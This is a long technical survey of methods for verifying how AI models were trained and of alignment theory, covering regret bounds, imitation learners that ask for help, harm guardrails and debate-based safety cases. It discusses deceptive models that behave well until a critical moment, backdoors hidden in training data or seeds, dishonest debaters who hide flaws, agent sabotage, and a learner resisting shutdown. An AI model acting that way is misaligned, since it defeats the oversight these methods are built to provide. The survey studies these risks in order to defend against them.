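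Making a training run exactly repeatable now adds less time than it once did. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that it adds 1.6% to 8.2% to the training time of a 7-billion-weight Llama model. But the largest models also split individual layers across several GPUs, and the existing deterministic settings for this reduce communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%.

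### Re-running parts of a run

Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning, in which the trainer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and records the training settings, which examples each step used, and a hash of those examples. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably when the data change, so publishing it commits the trainer to the data without revealing them. The verifier first tests whether the initial weights look random. If training started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof. The verifier then re-runs the segments between checkpoints in which the weights changed most, and accepts the run if each result is close enough to the next checkpoint.

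Jia and colleagues wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model, so their method only had to ensure that forging a training log took more computation than honest training. Other researchers later showed that forged logs could pass the check with less computation than honest training.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set the stricter goal of catching false claims about the data even from a trainer willing to use more compute than an honest run needs. The trainer gives the verifier the data, code and checkpoints. The trainer must compute the random seed from hashes of all the training data and a number of its choice. Since the seed determines the initial weights and the order of the examples, altering one character of the data changes both unpredictably.

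Language models briefly memorize the text they have just trained on, so a model's loss, relative to its loss on unseen text, is lowest on its most recent training segment. The verifier then needs to measure this on only 1% of the text to show whether each checkpoint follows the segment that the trainer claims. However, the tests are heuristics without a security proof, and they can miss small amounts of added data, which might be enough to plant a backdoor.

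*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) randomly chooses which training segments to re-run, which makes the chance of detection easy to calculate. A scientist posts a blueprint with the dataset, architecture and settings, then trains the model and commits to a hash of the checkpoints after each pass through the data. If the scientist never computed a fraction s of the segments, a check of k random segments misses this with probability at most (1−s)ᵏ. For s = 10%, checking 29 segments gives at least a 95% chance of detection.

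The experiments used k = 10. Between 31% and 47% of runs passed the check with a tenth of the training missing, but none passed with half of it missing. The check caught every run with tampered gradients or wrong labels, because these affect every segment. It would have only a 1.5% to 12% chance of catching tampering in a single segment.

Rounding differences also force the verifier to be lenient. For one kind of image network, the allowed error reached 84% of the distance that the weights moved during a segment. The verifier accepted one 50-step segment even though the scientist had computed only the first 35 steps.

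In the second part of SciCheck, the verifier trains a reference model and compares its gradient statistics with the scientist's. This takes most of the compute but added little in the tests. The statistics could not distinguish fabricated runs from genuine ones, and re-running segments worked at least as well alone as it did combined with the statistics.

### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer convince others that a computation was correct without showing them the data or the weights. The trainer commits to both and expresses each training step as equations between whole numbers. The verifier then issues random challenges, which a false claim would almost certainly fail. For example, a protocol called sumcheck can confirm a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. The verifier doesn't repeat any of the training. *Infrastructure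 for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives the time to check a proof as milliseconds to seconds.

Producing the proof is the slow part. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) traces the method from logistic regression to deep networks. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, handled networks with millions of weights. Kaizen (2024) made long runs easier to check. Each Kaizen proof covers one training step and the validity of the previous proof, so the final proof doesn't grow with the length of the run (*Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network*, 2023). *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) gives a proving time of 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image classifier. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models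 via Directional Sharpness*, estimate that proving a full run of VGG-11 step by step would take 118,671 hours, or about 13.5 years.

For larger models, researchers have mostly proved fine-tuning steps that change only a small add-on. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step with a system called VeriLoRA takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

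Proofs about the finished model take much less computation. Tan and colleagues can prove a measure of model quality for VGG-11 in 89 minutes. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a committed language model's loss on text that an auditor chooses, with benchmarks on models of up to 13 billion weights. The proof doesn't cover the training steps, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on how many there were, but it also can't show which run produced the model.

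Existing proofs of training also replace floating-point numbers with whole numbers, so they describe a slightly different computation from the one GPUs normally perform. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking random parts of the real floating-point computation instead. The trainer would publish hashes of intermediate results during the run, and an independent device would record the traffic between machines. The researchers estimate a training overhead of 2% to 10% for a model with 405 billion weights. Their proposal is still a design with thirteen open problems, and they expect a working prototype to take about three years.

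Trusted hardware replaces the mathematical proof with a signature. A protected part of the chip hashes the program and data it loads, runs the program, and signs the hashes together with the result. The verifier checks the signature without rerunning the program. Xia and colleagues describe this as fast, but users must trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of its design. Only a few companies make such chips, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider a serious obstacle for agreements between countries. They estimate that new chips built for verification would take six to ten years.

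### Training Witnesses

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record every training update and re-run a random 1% of them. For each update, a program on the trainer's machine writes a signed record containing hashes of the batch and the optimizer's internal state, and fingerprints of the weights before and after. Each record also includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can alter an old record without breaking the chain. The program decides whether to re-run an update only after recording its result, so the trainer can't limit cheating to updates that won't be checked. The trainer's machines re-run the selected updates, and the verifier only has to check the chain. The verifier can also look up whether a particular passage, such as a test question, was in the training data.

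Copying and hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow matrix and hashes the much smaller result. The table compares the overhead of this method with that of the others.

| Method | What the verifier recomputes | Reported cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Segments with the largest updates | Storing checkpoints, plus the re-runs | ResNet-50, an image classifier |
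| Proof-of-training-data | Losses on 1% of the data, and suspicious segments | 1.3% of training, plus the re-runs | 1 billion weights |
| SciCheck | Random segments and a reference run | 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining | 500,000 weights |
| Kaizen | Nothing | 15 minutes of proving per step | VGG-11, an image classifier |
| VeriLoRA | Nothing | 2 to 4 minutes of proving per step | 13 billion weights, fine-tuning only |
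| Training Witnesses | Nothing | Up to 19% more training time and 11% more memory | 2 billion weights |

If a false update changes the fingerprint, a re-run exposes it, so each such update has a 1% chance of being detected. A trainer who falsifies 299 of these updates has a 95% chance of being caught, but a single false update goes undetected 99% of the time.

In principle, some changes to the weights leave the fingerprint unchanged. Liu and Sharma prove that any such change must affect more than a minimum number of weights, and each re-run also compares one random weight. But if a change affected 1,000 weights out of 2 billion, that comparison would find it only once in 2 million re-runs on average, so the worst-case guarantee is weak. In their experiments, however, the system detected every attempt they made to alter a 100-million-weight model without disturbing its fingerprint. The proof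 about fingerprints also assumes exact arithmetic, so only experiments support the use of fingerprints with rounded arithmetic.

A dishonest trainer could also hide a dataset in the training code's update function and train on it without including it in the official list of data. Liu and Sharma therefore require the honest update function f to satisfy K(f) ≤ B, where K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes f. No algorithm can calculate K in general, so their system measures the size of the compiled update program instead. A limit of one megabyte, for example, would rule out a hidden copy of the web but leave room for several hundred pages of text.

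A trainer might also hide something in the initial weights. Liu and Sharma assume that a trainer can't hide much there, since the verifier can inspect the weights. The backdoor theorem gives some reason to doubt this, because for certain learners, tampered random numbers pass every efficient inspection. It would be safer for the verifier to supply the seed.

The biggest assumption is about the recording program, which runs on a machine the trainer controls. In the formal security argument, this program produces a cryptographic proof of its own execution. The fast version, which produced the figures in the table, instead relies on scrambled code that Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can't alter or imitate.

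### Checking only what the theorem needs

*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* explains why black-box audits cannot establish differential privacy. By an argument like that of Goldwasser and colleagues, a training service can appear private in every audit and still reveal the dataset to anyone with a secret key. The paper gives a way to check privacy that computes fewer gradients than training does. The verifier checks only the facts that the privacy proof uses, without repeating the training run.

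The method works for convex losses. Training has about log₂n phases for n examples, and each phase minimizes the loss on part of the data plus a penalty for moving away from the previous weights. The penalty makes this sum curve upward by at least λ in every direction. The trainer's weights must therefore lie within g/λ of the minimum, where g is the length of the gradient at those weights, however the trainer found them. Replacing one example moves the minimum only slightly, so noise of a known size can hide the difference.

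In each phase, the verifier helps generate the noise and uses a zero-knowledge proof to check that the gradient is small. Successive phases use half, a quarter, an eighth of the data and so on, so all the checks together need about n gradients for n training examples. The fastest known training methods with equally good privacy and accuracy can need around n^1.5. For 60,000 examples, that is about 15 million gradients to train and 60,000 to verify, ignoring constant factors.

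Verification with the new method requires fewer gradients than training but takes longer, because computing a gradient inside a zero-knowledge proof is so slow. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, verification took about three hours on a laptop, while training took less than 20 seconds on a GPU. An earlier method that checked DP-SGD step by step needed about 100 hours. Because the new method requires a convex loss, it could cover the last layer of a neural network but not the rest.

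### What a genuine certificate leaves open

When a guarantee covers every run of a training procedure, evidence that a model came from that procedure is enough to apply the guarantee, provided that the certified code matches the code in the theorem. Training code verified in a proof assistant would help ensure that match. A guarantee that covers only most runs is weaker because the trainer can choose which run to release. Enough attempts will probably produce a model without the guaranteed property, and a dishonest trainer could release that model with a genuine certificate. SciCheck's public ledger keeps every posted attempt, and Training Witnesses counts an abandoned run as a rejection, but neither records private trial runs. The verifier should therefore choose the seed after the trainer has committed to the code and data.

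The evidence shows which procedure ran, not whether the procedure is good. Nguyen and colleagues note that SciCheck confirms that a run followed its blueprint but not how the scientist arrived at the blueprint. Goldwasser and colleagues similarly note that verifying outsourced training works when the customer specifies the procedure and the company only supplies computing power, but is much harder when the customer also relies on the company's expertise. A company could openly declare a dataset full of flattery, train on it exactly as stated, and receive a valid certificate for a model that flatters its users.

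## Regret and imitation bounds in alignment theory

Proof that a model came from a stated procedure would be most useful if someone had also proved that the procedure yields safe models. Some alignment researchers are trying to prove safety results of this kind, mostly for idealized learners that nobody could run at scale. They want to know which assumptions would make it safe for an advanced agent to learn and act in a world it doesn't fully understand.

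The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is to state precisely what a safe and capable agent should do, and then find algorithms that provably do it. In her overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she compares this to cryptography, where a proof reduces confidence in a protocol's security to confidence in a few assumptions. People still have to check those assumptions, since a provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. She usually aims to prove a bound on regret.

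### Regret and traps

Regret is how much less reward a learner collects than the best policy for the same environment would. A learner that chooses between two slot machines loses a little whenever it tries the worse one, but good algorithms keep the total regret over T rounds to roughly √T. After 10,000 rounds that is about 100, or 0.01 per round, and the average keeps shrinking as T grows. Theorists call this sublinear regret, and they usually use it to define precisely what it means for an agent to have learned its environment.

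With slot machines, a bad choice affects only one round. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an environment where a mistake is permanent. The agent starts in a state that gives a reward of 1 per round. Action a keeps it there, while action b moves it to a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever, whatever the agent does next. In a second environment, the two actions have swapped roles.

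The two environments look identical until the agent acts. If it first takes action a with probability p, it falls into the trap with probability 1−p in one environment and p in the other. One of these probabilities is at least 1/2, so over T rounds the agent's expected regret in that environment is at least (T−1)/2. More computing power doesn't help, because the agent can only tell the environments apart by taking an action that may trap it.

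Most regret theorems avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the environment regularly resets. Kosoy points out that algorithms built on these assumptions explore at random and eventually enter every trap they encounter. This behavior may be acceptable in a video game, but it is not acceptable in surgery.

Learning can also be impractically slow even in an environment without traps. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of an agent that earns a reward only after typing the right password, one binary digit at a time. A 20-digit password contains only 20 bits of information, but there are about a million possible passwords, and each wrong guess rules out only one.

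### Handing decisions to an adviser

In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any decision to an adviser, such as a human expert. The adviser's action has the same effect as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees both the action and the result. Kosoy allows the adviser to be mediocre, but assumes that the adviser never enters a trap and, in every state, has a probability above ε of choosing an action that is optimal in the long run.

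The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser's habits. It draws one of them at random according to their current probabilities and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the adviser would never take that action in this state. If so, the action might lead to a trap, so the agent delegates to the adviser. It also discards hypotheses that have become too improbable.

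In the two-action example, each action is a trap under one of the hypotheses, so the agent delegates its first move. The adviser takes action a. An adviser who avoids traps would not do that in the second environment, so the agent can rule out that environment and act alone from then on.

Kosoy discounts each later round's reward by a factor γ, which makes 1/(1−γ) the effective number of rounds. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible loss, her theorem bounds the regret by

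C · (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t + 1))^(1/4) · (1−γ)^(1/4).

Here |A| is the number of actions, t measures how bad a recoverable mistake can be, and C is an unspecified constant. The last factor goes to zero as the horizon grows. The number of delegations grows as the fourth root of the horizon, so making the horizon 10,000 times longer multiplies the delegations by only about ten. An agent that always delegated would avoid every trap but could fail to meet the regret bound, because the adviser may choose badly among safe actions.

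The bound is very loose at realistic scales. With 100 hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1, C = 1 and t = 0, it falls below 1 only when the horizon exceeds 55 trillion rounds. The proof also requires finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

Kosoy later sketched a scheme that relaxes the strong assumption that the adviser never enters a trap. It aims to make the AI no more likely to cause a catastrophe than the person it is helping. Suppose the person has at most a 1% chance of entering a trap in the next hour. If the AI draws five plans from an accurate model of what the person might do and follows the one it ranks highest, the chance of a trap is at most 5%, even if the ranking is wrong. The AI takes over only when the expected improvement outweighs this extra risk.

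### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Kosoy's delegation theorem assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses. An agent in the real world can't meet this condition, because a complete description of its environment would include the computer it runs on and other agents that are modelling it. If two agents each simulate the other, the simulation never ends.

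Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can specify how objects fall and leave open how people behave. The agent judges each action by the lowest expected reward it has under any distribution in the set.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove regret bounds for such learners. Their models assign each action a convex set of distributions over outcomes. The environment may pick a different distribution from the set every round, even in response to the learner's past actions. They measure regret against the best reward that the model guarantees.

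Suppose a courier's side-street route is on time 70% of the time, and the motorway 60% to 90% of the time, depending on other drivers. The best guaranteed rate is 70%, so low regret means that the courier's record approaches at least 70%. If the learner's class also contains a narrower, true model in which the motorway is on time at least 85% of the time, the record has to approach at least 85%, even though the broader model guarantees only 70%.

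For tasks that repeat over T episodes, each with H steps, S states and A actions, the new regret bound grows like H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew like H²(SAT²)^(1/3). With a hundred times as many episodes, the new bound rises about tenfold and the old one about 22-fold. But the algorithm that achieves the new bound isn't computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can match the √T rate.

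The theorem doesn't deal with traps, because a model must hold after every possible history, so no decision can lower the rewards the model guarantees in later rounds. Delegation handles traps but requires one of finitely many hypotheses to be exactly right. A real agent would face traps without having an exactly correct hypothesis.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies a learner that tries to act as a human demonstrator would, without using rewards. The environment never resets, and the learner can ask the demonstrator to choose an action for it.

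The imitator assigns probabilities to possible models of the demonstrator and updates them by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts. It ranks the models from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those above it. It then sets its own probability of taking each action to the lowest that any kept model gives. If the kept models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator to act.

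Suppose the imitator has kept two models of a driver at a junction. One gives a 70% chance of turning left and a 30% chance of turning right, and the other gives 50% for each. The imitator turns left by itself 50% of the time, turns right by itself 30% of the time, and asks the remaining 20% of the time. If either model gave no chance of turning right, the imitator would never turn right without asking.

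The guarantees hold as long as the imitator keeps the true model. Let w be that model's initial probability. The inverse of its current probability starts at 1/w, and its expected value never rises as evidence comes in. By a standard inequality, the probability that the inverse ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α/w. The imitator always keeps a model whose probability is above α, so it keeps the true one forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, the chance of losing the true model is at most 0.1%.

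Now suppose that the first model of the driver is the true one. The imitator turns right by itself 30% of the time. In the 20% of cases when it asks, the driver turns right 30% of the time, which adds 6%. The total is 36% instead of 30%. In general, if the imitator asks with probability q, no action becomes more than 1 + q times as likely as under the demonstrator. Over a long run these factors multiply, and a factor of 1.2 repeated 100 times is about 80 million. The proof therefore needs a limit on how much the imitator asks over its whole lifetime:

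E[Σ qₜ³] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where |A| is again the number of actions. The total on the left is finite over an endless run, so q must shrink toward zero. The number of questions may still be infinite. With qₜ = 1/√t, the cubes add up to only about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps.

The main theorem concerns any event that could happen within t steps. Let p be its probability if the demonstrator acts throughout, and let K be t² times the right-hand side above. Leaving out smaller terms, the probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true model is kept is at most

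K / (ln(K/p))³.

The bound goes to zero as p does, but slowly. Once p is very small, squaring it lowers the bound only about eightfold. The theorem applies however bad the event is, which matters for catastrophes because a demonstrator may have an excellent reason never to cause one.

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a made-up travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, with about half a million possible models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it queried the demonstrator 487 times on average, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. The theorems guarantee far less. If all the models start out equally likely, the bound on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although that sum can't exceed 32,768. The bound on a bad event is informative only if the demonstrator's own chance of causing it is below about 1 in 10^(2.7 × 10¹⁹).

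The theorem also assumes that the demonstrator and environment don't react to who chose an action, and it requires an α well below w, which designers would have to guess. Its most important assumption is realizability, which Cohen and colleagues concede is infeasible in many settings. An imitator is only about as capable as its demonstrator, but Kosoy argues in an interview with Will Petillo that a safe AI must also be capable enough to defend people against dangerous ones. She doubts that systems based on human imitation would stay aligned that far beyond their training data.

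### A bound on harm for other agents

The same set of kept models can also be used to check an agent that isn't an imitator. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses hypotheses about the world, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action causes a specified harm. A guardrail takes the highest probability among the kept hypotheses and blocks the action if it exceeds a limit. If the kept hypotheses give probabilities of 0.1%, 0.4% and 3%, the guardrail uses 3%. By the argument above, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the true hypothesis stays in the set throughout, so the true chance of harm never exceeds the guardrail's figure.

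When the data are independent examples, the theorem requires only one cautious hypothesis, the one with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. With enough data, the true hypothesis becomes the most probable. The cautious hypothesis can then have the highest product only if it predicts at least as much harm as the true one, so its prediction is an upper limit on the true harm. But the theorem doesn't determine how much data is enough.

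Both versions assume that the true hypothesis is in the class and that someone can define the harm and calculate the probabilities exactly. Caution can also block every useful action if one hypothesis that overestimates harm has enough weight.

Bengio and colleagues built on this work in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions instead of pursuing goals. They suggest training a neural network with an objective whose exact optimum gives the correct Bayesian probabilities, so that its answers should improve as computing power grows. This argument is about the limit and does not quantify the error of a network trained for a finite time.

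### Does the imitator solve inner alignment?

An inner alignment failure occurs when a trained system pursues goals other than those it was trained for. The most worrying case is a deceptive model, which behaves well during training only so that it can act on its own goals later. Cohen announced the imitation result on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). Some of the imitator's candidate models might be deceptive, predicting the demonstrator perfectly until a critical moment. But the imitator acts alone only to the extent that all the models it keeps agree, so one model that still predicts the demonstrator correctly is enough to make it ask the demonstrator when a deceptive model diverges.

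Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", first objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by making the learner a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew this after Rohin Shah explained that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which selects among models that may have goals of their own. Hubinger still objected that real training is quite different, because gradient descent produces one network instead of a ranked list of models. He added that the existence of an honest model helps little if training finds a deceptive one first.

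Kosoy considered this a gap in the theory of deep learning, separate from inner alignment. She suggested training a population of networks and checking how well they agree. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process probably behave alike, so they could all be deceptive. The seed experiments described earlier partly support his reply. The predictions of larger language models converged late in training, although models with different seeds still disagreed on many individual answers.

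Paul Christiano asked how many questions the imitator would need. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses, one of them true, and 1,000 decisions that could each end in catastrophe. In 999 of the decisions, a single bad hypothesis disagrees with all the others. In the remaining one, every bad hypothesis recommends the same catastrophic action and only the true one disagrees. The imitator always sees one hypothesis disagree with the rest and can't tell whether it is the true one, so it has to ask every time. Cohen found this scenario unrealistic, because most wrong models would make frequent mistakes and soon drop out. Christiano answered that a competent deceptive model would hardly ever make a mistake.

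Kosoy then sketched an algorithm for yes-or-no decisions and predictable demonstrators. Let ε be an upper limit on the total initial probability of all malign hypotheses, and δ a lower limit on the initial probability of the true one. The learner acts if the hypotheses for one answer outweigh those for the other by more than ε, or if all hypotheses give the same answer. Otherwise it asks the demonstrator. The number of questions is on the order of ln(1/ε) + ε/δ, which is about 100 for ε = 1% and δ = 0.01%.

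Christiano agreed that this worked in the simple case but thought ε/δ might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Under a prior that favours short programs, a deceptive model needs to be only 100 bits shorter than the honest one to get that advantage, and the models might be a trillion bits long. Cohen expected the honest model to be shorter, since a deceptive one has to work out the right answer and also decide when to betray. Christiano replied that part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, because a short program can generate a longer one and run it. The imitation theorem can't resolve this disagreement, because it takes the initial probabilities as given.

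Cohen and Hutter (2025) return to the dispute in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They examine six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, including one by Christiano and the deceptive alignment argument of Hubinger and colleagues, and explain why they think each one fails. Even if they are right about all six, that is weaker than a proof that such an imitator is safe.

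### Could a human-level learner have a guarantee?

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, doubts that anyone will prove strong guarantees for learners as capable as people. He argues that an algorithm able to invent new scientific concepts probably has to direct its own thinking, by noticing odd patterns, choosing what to study and planning how to study it. Such an algorithm might resist being switched off because staying on helps it learn. Byrnes therefore expects that either nobody will ever prove a regret bound for a human-level learner, or the proof will need a long lemma showing that the algorithm is aligned. In the second case, the regret bound would add little to what the lemma already proved.

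This seemed circular to Kosoy, because she couldn't see what the lemma would be if not a kind of performance guarantee. Byrnes suggested that the lemma could be about whether the algorithm's internal goals match the stated objective as its understanding grows. They disagree partly about method, since Kosoy hopes to derive safety from performance and Byrnes expects that proofs will have to deal with goals directly.

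Kosoy's positive argument is that powerful learners already exist, namely human brains and deep networks. No algorithm can learn everything, so these must learn some class of environments well, and their generality suggests that the class has a simple description. She also claims that the average regret of any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must vanish in the limit, relative to some natural prior. In her view, deep reinforcement learning also meets such a bound, but theorists haven't identified the prior or the rate.

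The claim can't hold for every prior. If the two environments in the trap example are equally likely, the average regret of an agent without an adviser never vanishes. Even if a suitable prior exists for deep learning, nobody can use the guarantee without knowing that prior, since it might give almost no weight to the situations that matter. Kosoy told Petillo that theorists can only partly describe what neural networks can learn, and only in very simple cases, such as networks with two or three layers.

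## Debate training and asymptotic guarantees of honesty

Kosoy hopes to derive a system's safety from a theorem about its performance. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have worked out what such an argument would require for a training method called debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. The central evidence is a theorem about training.

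### Debate as a training game

People can train a model on their own judgements only if they can tell good answers from bad ones. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 to get past this limit. One AI system, Alice, answers a question, and another, Bob, attacks the answer. A human judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. Alice and Bob can be the same model with different instructions.

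The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. Suppose Alice has written a large change to a program, and Bob claims that one function returns a wrong value. Alice traces the function step by step, and Bob disputes a step that calls a software library. The dispute comes down to which version of the library is installed, which the judge can look up.

In an equilibrium of the game, neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. If Alice answers correctly in every equilibrium, training that reaches an equilibrium produces correct answers. UK AISI calls this kind of result an asymptotic guarantee, meaning a proof that a process given enough resources, such as training time, network capacity and good human data, yields a system that meets a specification. The specification here is honesty, which Buhl and colleagues define as giving correct answers.

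UK AISI prefers this approach to testing alone because tests of current models may be too weak as evidence about more advanced ones. It also thinks full formal verification of a model is probably too hard. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes the approach as a middle ground, in which a proof covers the equilibrium and experiments show whether training has reached it.

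### The four claims

In the safety case, an AI company uses an agent for its own research. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, doing work that would take people one or two weeks. It then sends out a paper, and the company resets the data centre. The main danger is sabotage, such as a paper with false results. The company has to defend four claims.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
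| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the whole game | Theorists have proved that suitable strategies exist, under conditions. That training finds them is an assumption |
| At equilibrium, at most a small fraction of answers are wrong | Proved relative to an ideal debate, under conditions. The reliability of human judges is left to experiment |
| Continued training holds that error rate during deployment | Proved for convex losses, assumed for neural networks |
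| The setting tolerates that error rate | Assumed, with support from an analysis of possible attacks |

Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet make a strong argument this way, and that developers need much better techniques before relying on one.

### Has training reached an equilibrium?

Engineers can see when training stops improving the players. This suggests a local equilibrium, where small changes to either player's weights no longer help. The safety case needs a global equilibrium, where neither player could do better even with a very different strategy. Buhl and colleagues offer only weak evidence that training can reach one. They point to efficient algorithms that find equilibria in games small enough to write out as a table, but debate between neural networks is too large to write out this way.

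Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model produces. If the best reply to an argument comes up once in a billion attempts, training on a million debates will almost certainly never reward it. A convergence proof must therefore assume that the model produces the strategies that training would reward, and no one yet knows how to guarantee this. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a guarantee a major gap. They suggest training one debater, Bob, further while the other, Alice, stays fixed, and checking whether her reward falls. If it doesn't, that is some evidence of an equilibrium, provided the extra training also explores well.

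Most debate theory also assumes that the debaters know how the judge decides. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who must learn this from the judge's verdicts, without seeing the correct answers. They construct problems that cooperating debaters would learn after a constant number of mistakes but opposing debaters can never learn. Debate training may therefore be unable to find a winning strategy even when one exists. These examples were specially built, so they don't show how common the problem is.

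### When neither debater can find the flaw

Irving and colleagues proved that debate works when both players have unlimited computing power. When players have limited computing power, a dishonest player can win by hiding a flaw in its argument where neither player can find it.

Suppose x is the product of two large primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. Bob can use a fast test to show that she is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice splits the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob has to pick the range where she is wrong, then a smaller range inside it, and so on. This amounts to factoring x, which no known method can do quickly on ordinary computers. If he guesses, his chance of picking correctly in all d rounds is 1 in 10^d. Beth Barnes described such obfuscated arguments in 2020, after they had appeared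 in experiments with human debaters.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob an easier task. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to them. Alice then chooses which subclaim to pursue and must say whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low.

In the example, Bob can answer that exactly one range contains a factor and that all ten are equally likely. Each of Alice's subclaims then has a 90% chance of being true, but the chance that all ten are true is zero, which matches Bob's view that x is not prime. Suppose Alice picks a range, says the 90% is "too low", and the judge can check the range. She gains 0.1 if it contains no factor and loses 0.9 if it does. Since she can't tell the ranges apart, her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

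The full game is zero-sum and has several rounds. Alice first receives a small reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's estimate of the original claim. In each later round, Bob's probabilities for the new subclaims imply an estimate for the claim above them. When the implied estimate differs from his earlier one, Alice gains the difference if she predicted its direction and loses it otherwise. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new estimate.

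### Stability and the theorem

A dishonest Bob could try to beat a truthful Alice by spreading one large error across many subclaims. If her claim requires 100 subclaims to be true, and all of them are, he can say that exactly one is false and that he doesn't know which. This rejects her claim completely, but his probability for each subclaim is only one percentage point too low, so Alice can win very little by challenging any one of them.

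The theorem therefore requires stability. A decomposition is s-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most s·ε. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues write ρ for s, but ρ has another meaning in the low-stakes bound below.) If a claim needs all 100 of its subclaims to hold, s is 100. Suppose instead the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. Reversing the conclusion would require overturning a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so s is 4. In this example, if Bob is completely wrong about the conclusion, he must be wrong by at least 0.25 about some study. Because errors can shrink by up to a factor of s each round, the payoffs grow by that factor to compensate.

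For d levels of subclaims, the theorem has two parts:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim and her decomposition is stable, answering truthfully earns her an average of at least 1/s^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- For every strategy of Alice's, some Bob of limited size holds her average payoff to at most P(Alice is right)/s^(d+1) + η, where a smaller η requires a larger Bob.

The second part holds even for unstable arguments. If Alice can support a true claim only with an unstable argument, the claim will be rejected, which makes the method less useful but not less safe.

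To prove the second part, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with a Bob who considers all answers equally likely. They correct his estimates by gradient descent, one step at a time, until Alice has no way to tell them from the truth. The problem is convex, so a limited number of steps is enough. Nobody could run this procedure, because it needs the true answers, but it proves that a suitable Bob exists.

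Another theorem guarantees that Alice answers more than a fraction 1−5ε of questions correctly in equilibria where she commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it, but its conditions are demanding. With s = 4, d = 5 and ε = 1%, it guarantees over 95% correct answers, and a truthful Alice earns about 1/4,096. Both players must then be within 1/409,600 of their best possible payoffs, and Alice's ability and the stability of her arguments may each fail on at most one question in 409,600. With ten subclaims per step, the limit on Bob's size is more than 10²² times the length of the question, ignoring a constant factor.

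An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of the co-authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected theorem.

### A guarantee for every question

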